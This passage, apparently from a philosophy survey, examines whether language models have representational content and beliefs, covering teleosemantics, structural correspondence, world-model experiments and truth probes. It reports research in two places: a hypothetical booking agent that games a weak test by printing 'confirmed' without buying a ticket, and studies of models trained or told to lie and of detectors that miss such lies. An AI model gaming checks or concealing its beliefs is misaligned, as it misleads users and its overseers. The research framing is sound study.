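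*Teleosemantics and Swampman* defends the historical view with an imaginary machine that makes scale models of whatever object someone puts into it. A model hat represents the hat it was copied from. If the machine malfunctions and produces a blob that looks like Elvis, the blob doesn't represent Elvis. Still, a hiker who found a rock that happened to be shaped just like Davidson's house could use it to work out the layout of the house. Swampman could use his brain states in the same way, and we could give each of them a "pragmatic" content according to what it fits and how he applies it.

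The difference would appear when something goes wrong. If Davidson applies his model of a beech to an elm, he is mistaken, because that model was based on beeches. If one of Swampman's states fits elms and beeches equally well, nothing makes it a concept of one rather than the other. This suggests that we could explain the random file's success by the match between its states and the world, but that there might be no fact about whether its response to a wolf was an error.

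The random file might later gain settled content. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, report that Nicholas Shea accepts that a new Swampman would lack such content, but thinks he would gain it by interacting with his environment and learning from feedback. The random file's weights don't change in ordinary use, so it would need further training. Since it already performs as well as the assistant, that training might change very little. A history theorist would then have to say that training can give a state a function by preserving it. Biology has a precedent, since selection can maintain a trait that every member of a species already has, by weeding out new mutations that would damage the trait.

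### Where learning is heading

Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* defines a representation's content by its future instead of its past. Suppose a representation N currently responds to a set of features F in an environment E. On this view, N's content is whatever property F⁺ it would very probably become better at indicating in E if "properly functioning" error-correction learning revised it.

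When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a big kitty. She had never been able to distinguish cats from tigers, so we can't easily point to an earlier time when her concept responded only to cats. But she was very likely to learn the difference, so Buckner concludes that her concept already meant *cat*. A frog that would never learn to stop snapping at pellets has no content of this kind, though it may have a simpler kind.

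The learner can revise her concept without knowing in advance what it will become. Someone who takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects it to quack, and when it doesn't, she has evidence of a mistake. She might then give more weight to quacking and less to shape. Changes that reduce later errors tend to last, so her concept gradually settles on a stable group of features, such as those of real ducks.

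Ravens hide food differently when another raven is watching, but they might represent only the direction of its gaze, not what it *sees*. In 2016, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner trained ravens to watch through a peephole as an experimenter hid food, and then to steal it. The ravens later guarded their own food when a peephole was open and they could hear recordings of other ravens, though they could see no other bird. Buckner argues that the ravens had represented seeing all along, because they could learn a new sign of it and use that sign in a new situation.

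Buckner excludes supervised learning, in which an outside signal provides the right answer, because whoever provides it is doing what the theory should explain. Pretraining fits his theory better, since the next word in the text shows whether the prediction was right. People write different things about dogs and wolves, so further pretraining would probably teach the system to distinguish them. The state that responds to both might become a better indicator of dogs, or of wolves, or split in two, which Buckner allows. But where most texts wrongly name Sydney as Australia's capital, pretraining would still favour "Sydney". Human ratings might correct this, but they look like the outside signals that Buckner excludes. His theory therefore gives little support to Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, which relies mainly on training with human ratings.

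It is also unclear how the theory applies to an assistant whose weights no longer change. Its weights would change if engineers trained it again. But Buckner wants content to depend on the system's own ability to detect and correct its errors, and here that ability seems to belong partly to the engineers.

This theory gives much more reason to attribute content to the random file. The same data and training program would change it exactly as they would change the assistant, so the two files seem to have the same forward-looking content. But history may still matter in two ways. Something has to determine when learning is "properly functioning", and selection is an obvious candidate. Buckner also builds forward-looking content on simpler contents, which he thinks come from evolution and basic learning. A theory that made no use of history would need another account of proper functioning and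 of these simpler contents.

### What people use the system for

Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of an opaque network can't get their functions the way a corkscrew does, from the intentions of the people who make and use it. Engineers don't write those parts by hand and usually don't know how they work, so they lack the beliefs they would need to intend a particular part to do anything.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, replies that the intention can be about the whole system. A system has a *deployment function* to do G if people design, deploy or use it to do G. One of its parts has the function of doing F if it contributes to G by doing F. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted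 concrete that would survive in the sea. According to the paper, the minerals therefore had the function of forming the structures.

On this account, if people use an assistant to answer questions about animals, and one of its states helps by carrying information about dogs, carrying that information is the state's function. The state misrepresents when it fails to do so. The assistant's training history is irrelevant, so a trained file, a merged one and even the random one would all have the same functions if they worked the same way and people used them for the same purpose. The paper argues that this account suits interpretability research, because researchers usually want to know how a model's parts contribute to the tasks people currently use it for.

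On this account, a network's content comes from people, as a map's does, so people must get their own content in some other way. The network's content also depends on who is using it. If one person uses the assistant to learn geography and another uses it to write a quiz full of wrong answers, the same state might be malfunctioning for one and working properly for the other.

States that work against what people want pose a more serious problem. Suppose training has taught the booking agent to detect when the test checks only for the word "confirmed", and to produce that word without buying a ticket. The state that detects the weak test doesn't contribute to booking flights, so it gets no function from that purpose. But a researcher investigating why there is no ticket would want to say that the agent represented the test as weak. She can say so under a history theory, because training strengthened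 the state for carrying that information.

### History as sufficient but not constitutive

Someone who can't accept the result about Swampman could keep most of teleosemantics by weakening it. She would claim only that the right history, together with the right internal organisation, is sufficient for content, and drop the claim that having a selected function is part of what it is to have content. The weaker claim is enough for the vector grounding argument, so she could still use that argument to argue that some of the assistant's states are about the world.

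But she could no longer deny content to a system because of its past. The random file fails her condition, but it could still have content. She would also lose the comparison with water, which depends on saying what content *is*. And she would need a new account of error, because if the random file can be wrong about a wolf, something other than a failure to perform a selected function must make it wrong. That might also be what makes the trained file wrong, and then she would have to say what its history adds.

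Her claim could also become too weak to be interesting. If she says only that a system's internal facts and its history together fix its content, someone who thinks the internal facts alone fix it will agree, since local supervenience implies wide supervenience. To disagree with him, she needs two systems that are the same inside but differ in content because of their histories. The twin weight files from the two planets may be an example. She could then say that history helps determine *which* content a state has, while allowing that a state with no history could have content of some kind.

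## Internal structure that mirrors the world

Structural theories of content start from cases where the parts of one thing are related in the same way as the parts of another. The usual example is a map. On a map with north at the top, the dot for Canberra is above the dot for Melbourne, just as Canberra is north of Melbourne. Even an accidental match can be useful, as a rock that happened to be shaped like Davidson's house would be to a hiker.

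A *structural correspondence* is a mapping that preserves relations. Suppose f assigns each internal state to something outside, R is a relation among the states, and S is a relation among the things outside. The mapping preserves the relation if, for any two states a and b:

R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b))

On the map, R is the relation "higher on the page than" and S is "further north than". R and S can be quite different kinds of relation. For example, the vectors in a network have no colour, but the distance between two of them might match how different two colours look.

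This idea is attractive for text-only models. The octopus on the telegraph cable has never touched a coconut, but its internal states might still form a pattern that matches the relations among coconuts, ropes and catapults. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that Anders Søgaard has answered Bender and Koller along these lines.

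### Too many matches

Suppose a network has three internal states with activation levels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Their order and relative spacing match those of three cities 200, 500 and 900 kilometres along a road, but also those of three prices, $2, $5 and $9. The structure of the states alone therefore doesn't make them represent cities rather than prices.

The mathematician Max Newman gave the general form of this objection in 1928, when he criticised Bertrand Russell's suggestion that we know only the structure of the physical world. We can pair the internal states one to one, in any way we like, with the members of any collection of the same size. We can then define a relation that holds between two members of the collection whenever R holds between their partners, and the mapping automatically preserves this relation. So if we know only that *some* relation among the things in the collection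 matches R, we know nothing about them except how many there are.

A structural theorist can exclude relations invented just to produce a match. This rules out Newman's construction but not the example of the prices, because costing more is an ordinary relation.

Landau and Keren discuss a popular hypothesis that large models are developing similar internal structure because they all approximate the same reality. They report that Gröger and colleagues proved in 2026 that the room for accidental correlations grows with scale, and that correcting for this removed much of the apparent similarity, though some local similarities remained. Even real similarity between two models wouldn't settle what either one represents, because two identical wavy lines could both depict coastlines or both depict share prices.

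Structural correspondence is therefore not sufficient for content. It may not be necessary either, since most theories allow an on-off state to have content even though it has almost no structure. Many structural theorists claim only that correspondence is part of what gives some representations their content.

### Correspondences that a system exploits

Rats have brain cells called place cells, each most active when the rat is in a particular familiar spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to excite one another, so the connections among cells match the layout of the places. In several models of how rats plan routes, this network can be active while the rat stays still, and finds a short route by following the connections. If these models are right, the rat reaches its food partly *because* the connections match the layout.

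Nicholas Shea holds that a correspondence gives a system's states content only if the system exploits it in this way. Williams divides this requirement into two parts. One is causal sensitivity, meaning that later processing must respond to the relation among the internal states. Shea imagines neurons whose slight differences in colour happen to match something in the environment. Nothing in the brain responds to those differences, so they represent nothing.

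The other part is success relevance, meaning the match has to help explain why the system succeeds at its task. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its own activity patterns, the asteroids have no bearing on whether the frog catches flies.

Shea counts an outcome as a success if it helped to create or preserve the behavior that produces it. This can happen through natural selection or learning from feedback. Shea adds a third process, in which a disposition helps a single individual to persist. For example, an animal that finds food stays alive and so keeps its disposition to find food.

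This answers whether the states are about the cities or the prices. Suppose a delivery robot uses the row of three states to decide where to stop next. Training rewarded it for completed deliveries, and it completes them because the states match the order of the cities. Then the states are about the cities. They also match the prices, but that match plays no part in the robot's success.

### What a text predictor succeeds at

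It is harder to say what a text-only model succeeds at, since it takes in and produces text and never has to travel to a place. Williams points out that its states could match something in the world without representing it. The match could be a coincidence or a side effect of a match with patterns in language. If people use the words for similar colours in similar contexts, statistics about those words will mirror the colours. A model that uses its match with the statistics will then match the colours too, but the match with the colours won't contribute to its success.

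There is some evidence of causal sensitivity. Williams describes experiments by Merullo and colleagues in which models answered questions about capital cities. At certain layers, a model that was on course to produce "Poland" added a particular vector and produced "Warsaw" instead. When the researchers added the same vector in other contexts, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams suggests that some models respond to the offset between a country's vector and its capital's vector, a relation between states, but admits that this is speculative.

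Success relevance depends on what the model's task is. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be failing at the task of naming capitals but succeeding at the task of predicting what people write. Following Shea, Williams looks at training to decide between these descriptions, and reaches a conclusion similar to Coelho Mollo and Millière's. The predictor's task is to produce probable text, while the assistant's includes getting the facts right. (The earlier worry that raters reward what they *believe* to be true applies here too.)

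The predictor's states may still be about more than text. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might first work out the real capital and then adjust the answer, or it might equally rely on word patterns throughout. Williams proposes an experiment to find out, using cases where the facts and the word patterns diverge. Australia is probably one, since "Australia" is likely to occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Researchers would edit the activations at some layer to match real countries and capitals more closely, then edit them to match the word patterns more closely, and see which edit helped more.

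"Helped" means that the output became more probable as text in the case of the predictor, and more accurate in the case of the assistant. The same pattern of activations could represent different things under these two measures, in which case fine-tuning would have changed what the pattern represents.

Chen and colleagues came close to this experiment in 2023. They pushed the activations of two pretrained models away from the values that a probe associated with a city's true coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations towards those values helped slightly. Williams thinks Chen and colleagues should have scored the models on probability instead of truth, because the models had only been pretrained, and should also have tested a match with word patterns for comparison.

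### Colours, places and dates

Most of the evidence concerns whether the correspondences exist. In a 2021 study that Williams describes, Abdou and colleagues gave colour words to three language models trained only on text. They compared the resulting activations with a standard three-dimensional colour space, where similar-looking colours are close together. The match was modest but statistically significant.

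Goldstein and Levinstein describe a related experiment on GPT-3 by Patel and Pavlick. After seeing a few examples that paired names for reddish colours with numerical codes, the model could pair names for blues with their codes. It could also do this with rotated versions of the colour space, where memorised pairs would not have helped because the usual codes were wrong. This is better evidence of exploitation than a match in geometry, because GPT-3 could hardly have got from reds to blues without using some relation between them. But the evidence is behavioural, and that relation could still come from patterns in how people use colour words.

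The best-known study, Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Llama-2, a family of pretrained models. For the largest model, linear probes accounted for 91% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude and 84% of the variation in the people's years of death. For places within New York City, they accounted for only 36% of the variation in latitude and longitude.

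Gurnee and Tegmark noted that a probe could predict locations well even if the model recorded only which country each place is in, because the probe itself could learn where the countries are. So they trained probes with one country left out. They measured a prediction's error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to the true location, so random guessing would give 50%. The error rose from 7% to 16% when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

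They also found single neurons that respond to place or date. When they fixed the activation of one of these neurons at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book came out. This shows that the neuron causally affects the model's predictions, but not that the model uses the map-like arrangement of thousands of places.

Later work has confirmed the geometry. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used a more flexible probe on some of the same data and found curved surfaces for time and space in a smaller Llama-2 model. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found signals of both in commercial text-embedding models, though longitude seemed to be encoded non-linearly.

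The meaning of the geometry is now more doubtful. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it, so no network processes the name. These vectors still accounted for 50–59% of the variation in coordinates and 42–57% of the variation in years of death. Llama-2 did considerably better, but mostly at getting places into the right country and people into the right century. Within a country or century, every method ordered the items poorly. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish people and places that share a name, matched the smallest Llama-2 model on years of death.

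*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation. How often two place names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places are, and the same is true of dates. The paper proves that this pattern produces map-like and timeline-like shapes in simple word-vector models, and finds that its predictions also hold for larger models.

This supports but doesn't establish the side-effect explanation that Williams warned about. Language mirrors geography, so a network that matches one will roughly match the other, and probing can't show which match the network exploits. Barenholtz says his comparison doesn't cover evidence from interventions.

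### Tracking a hidden process

Another line of research uses artificial data, so that researchers know exactly what structure to look for. A *hidden Markov model* is a process that moves at random among hidden states and prints symbols as it goes. Someone who sees only the symbols can assign a probability b(i) to each hidden state i. After a new symbol z, she should update to:

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) P(z, j | i) / P(z)

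Here P(z, j | i) is the probability that a process in state i prints z and moves to state j. Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, equally likely at first. In each state, the process prints the matching letter (a, b or c) 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. It then stays in that state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. After it prints one "a" and makes its move, the probability that it is in A should be 0.73, and the probability for B and C should be 0.135 each.

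Engineers call such a set of probabilities a belief state, though the term doesn't settle whether anything has a belief. Three probabilities that add up to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and each new symbol moves the point. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a three-state process for which these points form an intricate fractal. They found that a linear projection of the network's activations closely reproduced the fractal, and that the match was associated with lower prediction loss. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that the same geometry occurs in recurrent networks, an older design, and analyses how attention builds it in transformers.

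A match with a fractal is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and its correlation with lower loss suggests that the match helps the network succeed. But it would take an intervention to show that the network exploits the match.

There is also a problem about content. The probability of any future string is an average over the hidden states, weighted by the probabilities in b:

P(string) = Σᵢ b(i) P(string | i)

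In this experiment, activations that mirror the right probabilities for the hidden states also mirror the right probabilities for future symbols. The experiment therefore can't show whether the network represents the process that produces the symbols or only which symbols to expect.

### A taxi in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) produced the main evidence against coherent world models in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on lists of turns through Manhattan, some following shortest paths and others random walks, with a separate network for each kind of route. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Nearly every next turn the networks predicted was legal, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path on 97% of new trips.

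Vafa and colleagues argue that legal moves are weak evidence. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which a move is legal unless its column is full. A program that chose columns at random would make legal moves more than 99% of the time without keeping any record of the board.

So they devised stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. Even the random-walk network failed this "compression" test about half the time. The map they drew from its routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they replaced one turn in ten with a random legal turn, only 8% of the shortest-path network's routes were valid.

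These tests measure only outputs, so they can't distinguish a bad map from a good map that the network sometimes uses badly. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same networks. The last column of the table gives their results, and the other columns come from Vafa and colleagues.

| Routes in training | Legal next turns | Compression score (1 is perfect) | Valid routes with 10% random detours | Intersections identifiable from activations with at least 90% accuracy |
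|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | About 100% | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Near-shortest paths | About 100% | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | About 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The random-walk network has a very accurate map and uses it. Beckmann and colleagues edited its activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, one move from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network made the right move from the new position more than half the time. In another test, they activated the pattern for an intersection and fed in a turn. On 77% of streets, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most. The second test is closer to what Shea requires, because it concerns the relations between states.

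The network's errors come mainly from losing track of the taxi's location. Its patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, and on unusually long trips the pattern for the correct intersection weakens. The pattern for another intersection can then become the strongest, and the network makes a turn that would be legal at that intersection. This is a good example of misrepresentation, since the network has the right map but places the taxi at the wrong point on it. When the researchers strengthened the correct pattern throughout, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

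Beckmann and colleagues conclude that this network satisfies both structural correspondence and exploitation. A linear readout of the intersection patterns also predicts latitude and longitude almost perfectly (R² = 0.988), but they say they haven't shown that the network uses this correspondence. So a network can demonstrably exploit one correspondence while containing another that it may not use.

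The original verdict on the shortest-path network looks right. The network excelled at its usual task with only fragments of a map, so success alone does not show that a system exploits a complete one.

### Local rules in Othello

Vafa and colleagues also tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on randomly generated games did well on their stricter tests and played almost perfectly after forced detours, but the one trained on championship games did badly on both. The successful edits to the network's board, described earlier, therefore may not carry over to networks trained differently.

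Further evidence suggests that Othello-GPT relies partly on rules of thumb. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues that found a patchwork of such rules operating alongside the network's model of the board. For example, a rule might make a certain move more likely whenever the game so far includes two particular squares.

How far the network exploits the match between its states and the board depends on what the rules do. If they help the network work out the state of the board, which it then uses to choose moves, the match still explains its success. Shea's account doesn't require the network to compute the structure elegantly. If the rules lead directly to a move, the match explains only part of the success, and the network's states might represent the board in some positions but not in others.

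Even if a network makes full use of its internal map of Manhattan, it remains unclear whether the map represents the streets or only the rules for which lists of turns are legal. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that the rules of Othello are like a grammar that allows some sequences and forbids others, and the same is true of the turns in Manhattan. The street plan determines exactly which lists of turns are legal, so a structure that matches the streets also matches the grammar. Williams's experiment can't separate the two, because that would require cases where the text and the world diverge. If the network's turns steered a real taxi and training rewarded it for arriving, a closed road would create such a case, since a turn could be legal according to every list in the training data and still fail to get the passenger there.

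## What makes a representation a belief

A person can represent Sydney as the capital of Australia without believing that it is. They might suppose it to see what would follow, read aloud a quiz contestant's wrong answer, or write a novel in which Parliament meets beside Sydney Harbour. So a researcher who finds a state with that content in the assistant still has to find out whether it is a belief.

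Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that detecting concepts isn't enough to show what a system believes. The concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A researcher who could read the whole proposition would still need to know the system's *attitude* to it. It matters a great deal whether a system believes that a war has started or aims to start one. Philosophers call states such as belief, desire, supposition and hope *propositional attitudes*.

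### A role in inference and action

Representationalists such as Fodor and Dretske hold that believing something means having an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. Roughly, the system treats the content as true, which means it draws conclusions from that content together with its other beliefs and acts in ways that would satisfy its desires if the content were true.

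Supposing plays part of the same role as believing. Someone who supposes that it is raining can infer that the cricket match will be cancelled, just as she could if she believed it. But she ends up believing only that the match will be cancelled *if* it is raining, and she doesn't look for an umbrella.

As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, Fodor required mental representations not only to influence behavior but to do so in ways that match folk psychology, the everyday generalizations people use to explain one another's behavior. For example, someone who wants to see Parliament and believes that it is in Canberra will tend to go to Canberra. A state whose only effect was to make the assistant print "Canberra" after one particular question would influence behavior but wouldn't meet Fodor's requirement.

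Some evidence on this requirement comes from Musker and Pavlick, who gave GPT-4 stories about objects and tested what affected its judgment of whether an object counted as a mop. The stories varied why someone made the object, its physical structure, what a later user wanted to do with it, and how that person used it. People give more weight to an object's structure and use than to its maker's purpose, which hardly matters once they know the structure. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern. This suggests that it reasons about how purposes lead to structures and uses, but Musker and Pavlick don't conclude that it does, because answers alone don't reveal the states that produced them.

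Millière and Buckner report evidence, from research on models' internal workings, that language models can form a general mechanism for syllogisms that works whatever the argument is about. Knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override this mechanism when the two conflict. People similarly accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable. Fodor's requirement concerns ordinary reasoning, not perfect logic, so such errors don't count against the models.

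The predictor is an awkward case for representationalism. Beliefs guide action partly through desires, and it is unclear whether the predictor has any.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turn the representationalist idea into tests for language models. They look for an internal marker of truth that labels a claim as true or false, or gives it a degree of confidence, and that the model uses to produce its output. They propose four criteria that such a marker can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

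Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief, including those that treat belief as a pattern in behavior, don't require an internal marker. They also chose their criteria partly to be useful to researchers. They therefore don't intend the criteria as constitutive conditions, and a system that fails one might still have beliefs.

*Accuracy* requires the marker to be right reasonably often about things the model should know, because true beliefs should help explain why the model succeeds at its tasks. To measure accuracy, researchers run statements with known truth values through the model and compare the marker with those values. If the marker gives a degree of confidence x, they can use the Brier score, which assigns a penalty of (1 − x)² when the statement is true and x² when it is false. For a true statement, the penalty is 0.01 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.16 at a confidence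 of 0.6.

A state can support accurate readings without being a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster gets accurate predictions by reversing everything the uncle predicts. These reversed predictions aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own forecasts. A probe could likewise extract correct answers from activations that the network uses in some other way. The readings would then meet the accuracy requirement but not the use requirement.

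Accuracy is probably not necessary for belief. If every text in its training had said that Sydney was the capital, the predictor could reason correctly from that claim, and we would naturally call this a false belief. Herrmann and Levinstein consider asking instead whether the marked claims are reasonable given the training data, but they prefer accuracy because it is easier to test and does more to explain success. Those are good reasons to start with accurate markers, but they don't show that a systematically deceived network has no beliefs.

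*Coherence* requires the marker to follow the rules of logic and probability. Suppose a probe gives a probability of 0.9 to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and 0.7 to "Canberra is not the capital of Australia". Exactly one of these sentences is true, so the two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.6. Someone with those degrees of belief would think it fair to pay 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if Canberra is the capital, and 70 cents for one that returns a dollar if it isn't. If she bought both bets, she would lose 60 cents whether or not Canberra is the capital. Either the network's marker is incoherent or the probe has found something other than a marker of truth.

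The marker should also give the same reading to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and it should work for claims joined by "and" or "or". Without some coherence, there would be no good answer to the question of what the system thinks. Perfect coherence is too much to require, since people don't achieve it either. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing whether the claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities of the two should still add up to 1.

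A marker can be coherent but inaccurate. For example, if a state tracked what is true in the novel about Sydney, its readings could satisfy the laws of probability and still be wrong about Australia.

*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. A direction in the activations that pointed toward true statements about cities but toward false ones about numbers would not be uniform. A uniform marker would let researchers read off what a model believes about questions they can't answer themselves. They can test for uniformity by training a probe on some subjects and trying it on others.

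Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and that seems right. If a network marked truth in one way for geography and in another for arithmetic, and used both markers properly, we could still say it had beliefs about both.

An encyclopedia has the opposite problem. It presents claims about every subject in the same format, and most of them are true and consistent, but it doesn't use them for anything. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, whom Levinstein and Herrmann quote, compares language models to encyclopedias in this respect, and says that "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" would be only a figure of speech. Whether the comparison is fair depends on the last criterion.

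*Use* requires the marker to guide the model's output in a way appropriate to belief, because beliefs guide action. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a researcher who shifts the marker for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and then asks the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the marker was guiding its advice.

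Experiments so far have been less ambitious. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether simple statements were true or false, then edited the internal state thought to mark truth to see whether the model's verdicts changed. This can show that the state affects verdicts, but a belief should also affect advice and plans. Those effects are hard to test in general because an honest system and a deceptive one could use the same belief to opposite ends. Grammatical number is easier to test because we know which verb form should follow.

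A state can also guide output without being coherent. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the "reversal curse", in which models that can handle "A is B" fail with "B is A". For example, a model might correctly name the composer of an obscure opera but fail to name the opera when asked what that composer wrote. Something in the model guides the first answer, but it doesn't act like knowledge of the fact that answers both questions.

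### The search for a marker of truth

Azaria and Mitchell ran a well-known search for such a marker in 2023. As *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes, they ran true and false statements through two language models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and trained small neural networks, called probes, to classify the statements as true or false from the models' activations. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth. Their 6,084 statements included "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat".

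Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a larger model, with an extra set of statements about capitals. The probes were 69% to 97% accurate, depending on the topic and the layer. Then they tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

| Topic | Original statements | Negated, with no negations in training | Negated, after training on negations from the other topic |
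|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The ranges cover three layers. The results in the last column are especially bad because those probes had been trained on the original version of every statement whose negation they had to classify. But the word "not" still affected the probes' classifications, since their accuracy on negated facts would otherwise have been about 18%.

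Levinstein and Herrmann think the probes found a property that coincided with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and written in the style of Wikipedia". This resembles the dog and wolf problem, with truth in place of dogs. More varied data can exclude some of these properties but probably not all, because the researchers need statements they can label with confidence, and most of those are also widely believed and easy to check online.

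Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question and creates two statements, one that answers "yes" (x⁺) and one that answers "no" (x⁻). It adjusts the activations to hide the difference in wording, then looks for a probe p that minimises:

[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

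The first term penalises incoherence. The second penalises indecision, since otherwise a probe could get a perfect score by answering 0.5 to everything.

| Output for a statement and its negation | Incoherence | Indecision | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

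Even if the network is only 60% confident in a statement, the probe scores better by outputting 0.99, so its outputs can't be the network's degrees of belief. At best, they indicate whether the network takes the statement to be more likely true or false.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias. When one model, UnifiedQA, was given a misleading prompt full of wrong answers, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This would be expected if the model kept track of the truth internally while its output imitated the prompt. The prompt didn't mislead most of the other models, so they couldn't be used for the same test.

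When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with simple sentences and their negations, its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The lowest possible score was 50%, because the method doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true" and researchers choose whichever gives the higher accuracy. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones. The probe had mostly learned to detect negation, despite the adjustment meant to hide it.

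They also argue that no test of coherence alone could pick out truth. Let B mean that people commonly believe x. Then:

P(x and B) + P(not x, or not B) = 1

A state that marks statements as "true and commonly believed" therefore passes the same test as one that marks them as true. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related point that removing the difference in wording leaves the next most prominent difference in the activations, which may have nothing to do with what the model knows.

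The problem with negation is partly fixable. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that linear probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic also work on other topics and new types of statement. This is evidence for uniformity, but the marker may still depend on how a claim is presented. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests truth probes on altered versions of their original statements and concludes that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

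Another difficulty is that the assistant may neither believe nor disbelieve a statement. It might have no view about where a tiny company has its headquarters, but a probe that can only output "true" or "false" will assign it one anyway. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise several assumptions behind existing probes and propose a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes.

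Pretence is a harder test, because a pretender represents a claim as true *in the pretence*. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models play characters with false views, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, particularly at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. A probe could do well on easier tests by detecting that the model was playing a conspiracy theorist, without detecting which of the character's claims were false.

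### Beliefs put in by training

Engineers can also try to create a belief and see what it does. Suppose they fine-tune the assistant on thousands of invented articles reporting that Parliament has moved from Canberra to Perth. If only its answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" changes, it has probably just memorised a reply. If it has acquired a belief, then even when nobody has mentioned the move, it should also advise a new ambassador to look for a house in Perth, say that a flight from Sydney to the capital takes about five hours, and question a user's reference to yesterday's debate in Canberra.

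Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, studied 13 "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have some property so that researchers can study it. These models were trained to hold beliefs that contradicted what they said. Cooney verified the hidden beliefs in the reasoning the models wrote before answering, and checked that they carried over to tasks outside the training. This evidence is closer to what representationalists require than a probe's accuracy on a list of facts, because it concerns the role the supposed belief plays in reasoning.

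Cooney then tested four lie detectors. Across 31 models that had only been told to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. On the specially trained models, however, every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A detector that read the written reasoning was still 82% accurate (averaging its accuracy on lies and on honest answers), partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that appeared in that reasoning. Much of the hidden beliefs' effect on the models' answers may come through the written reasoning, in which case a probe trained on short statements could miss them.

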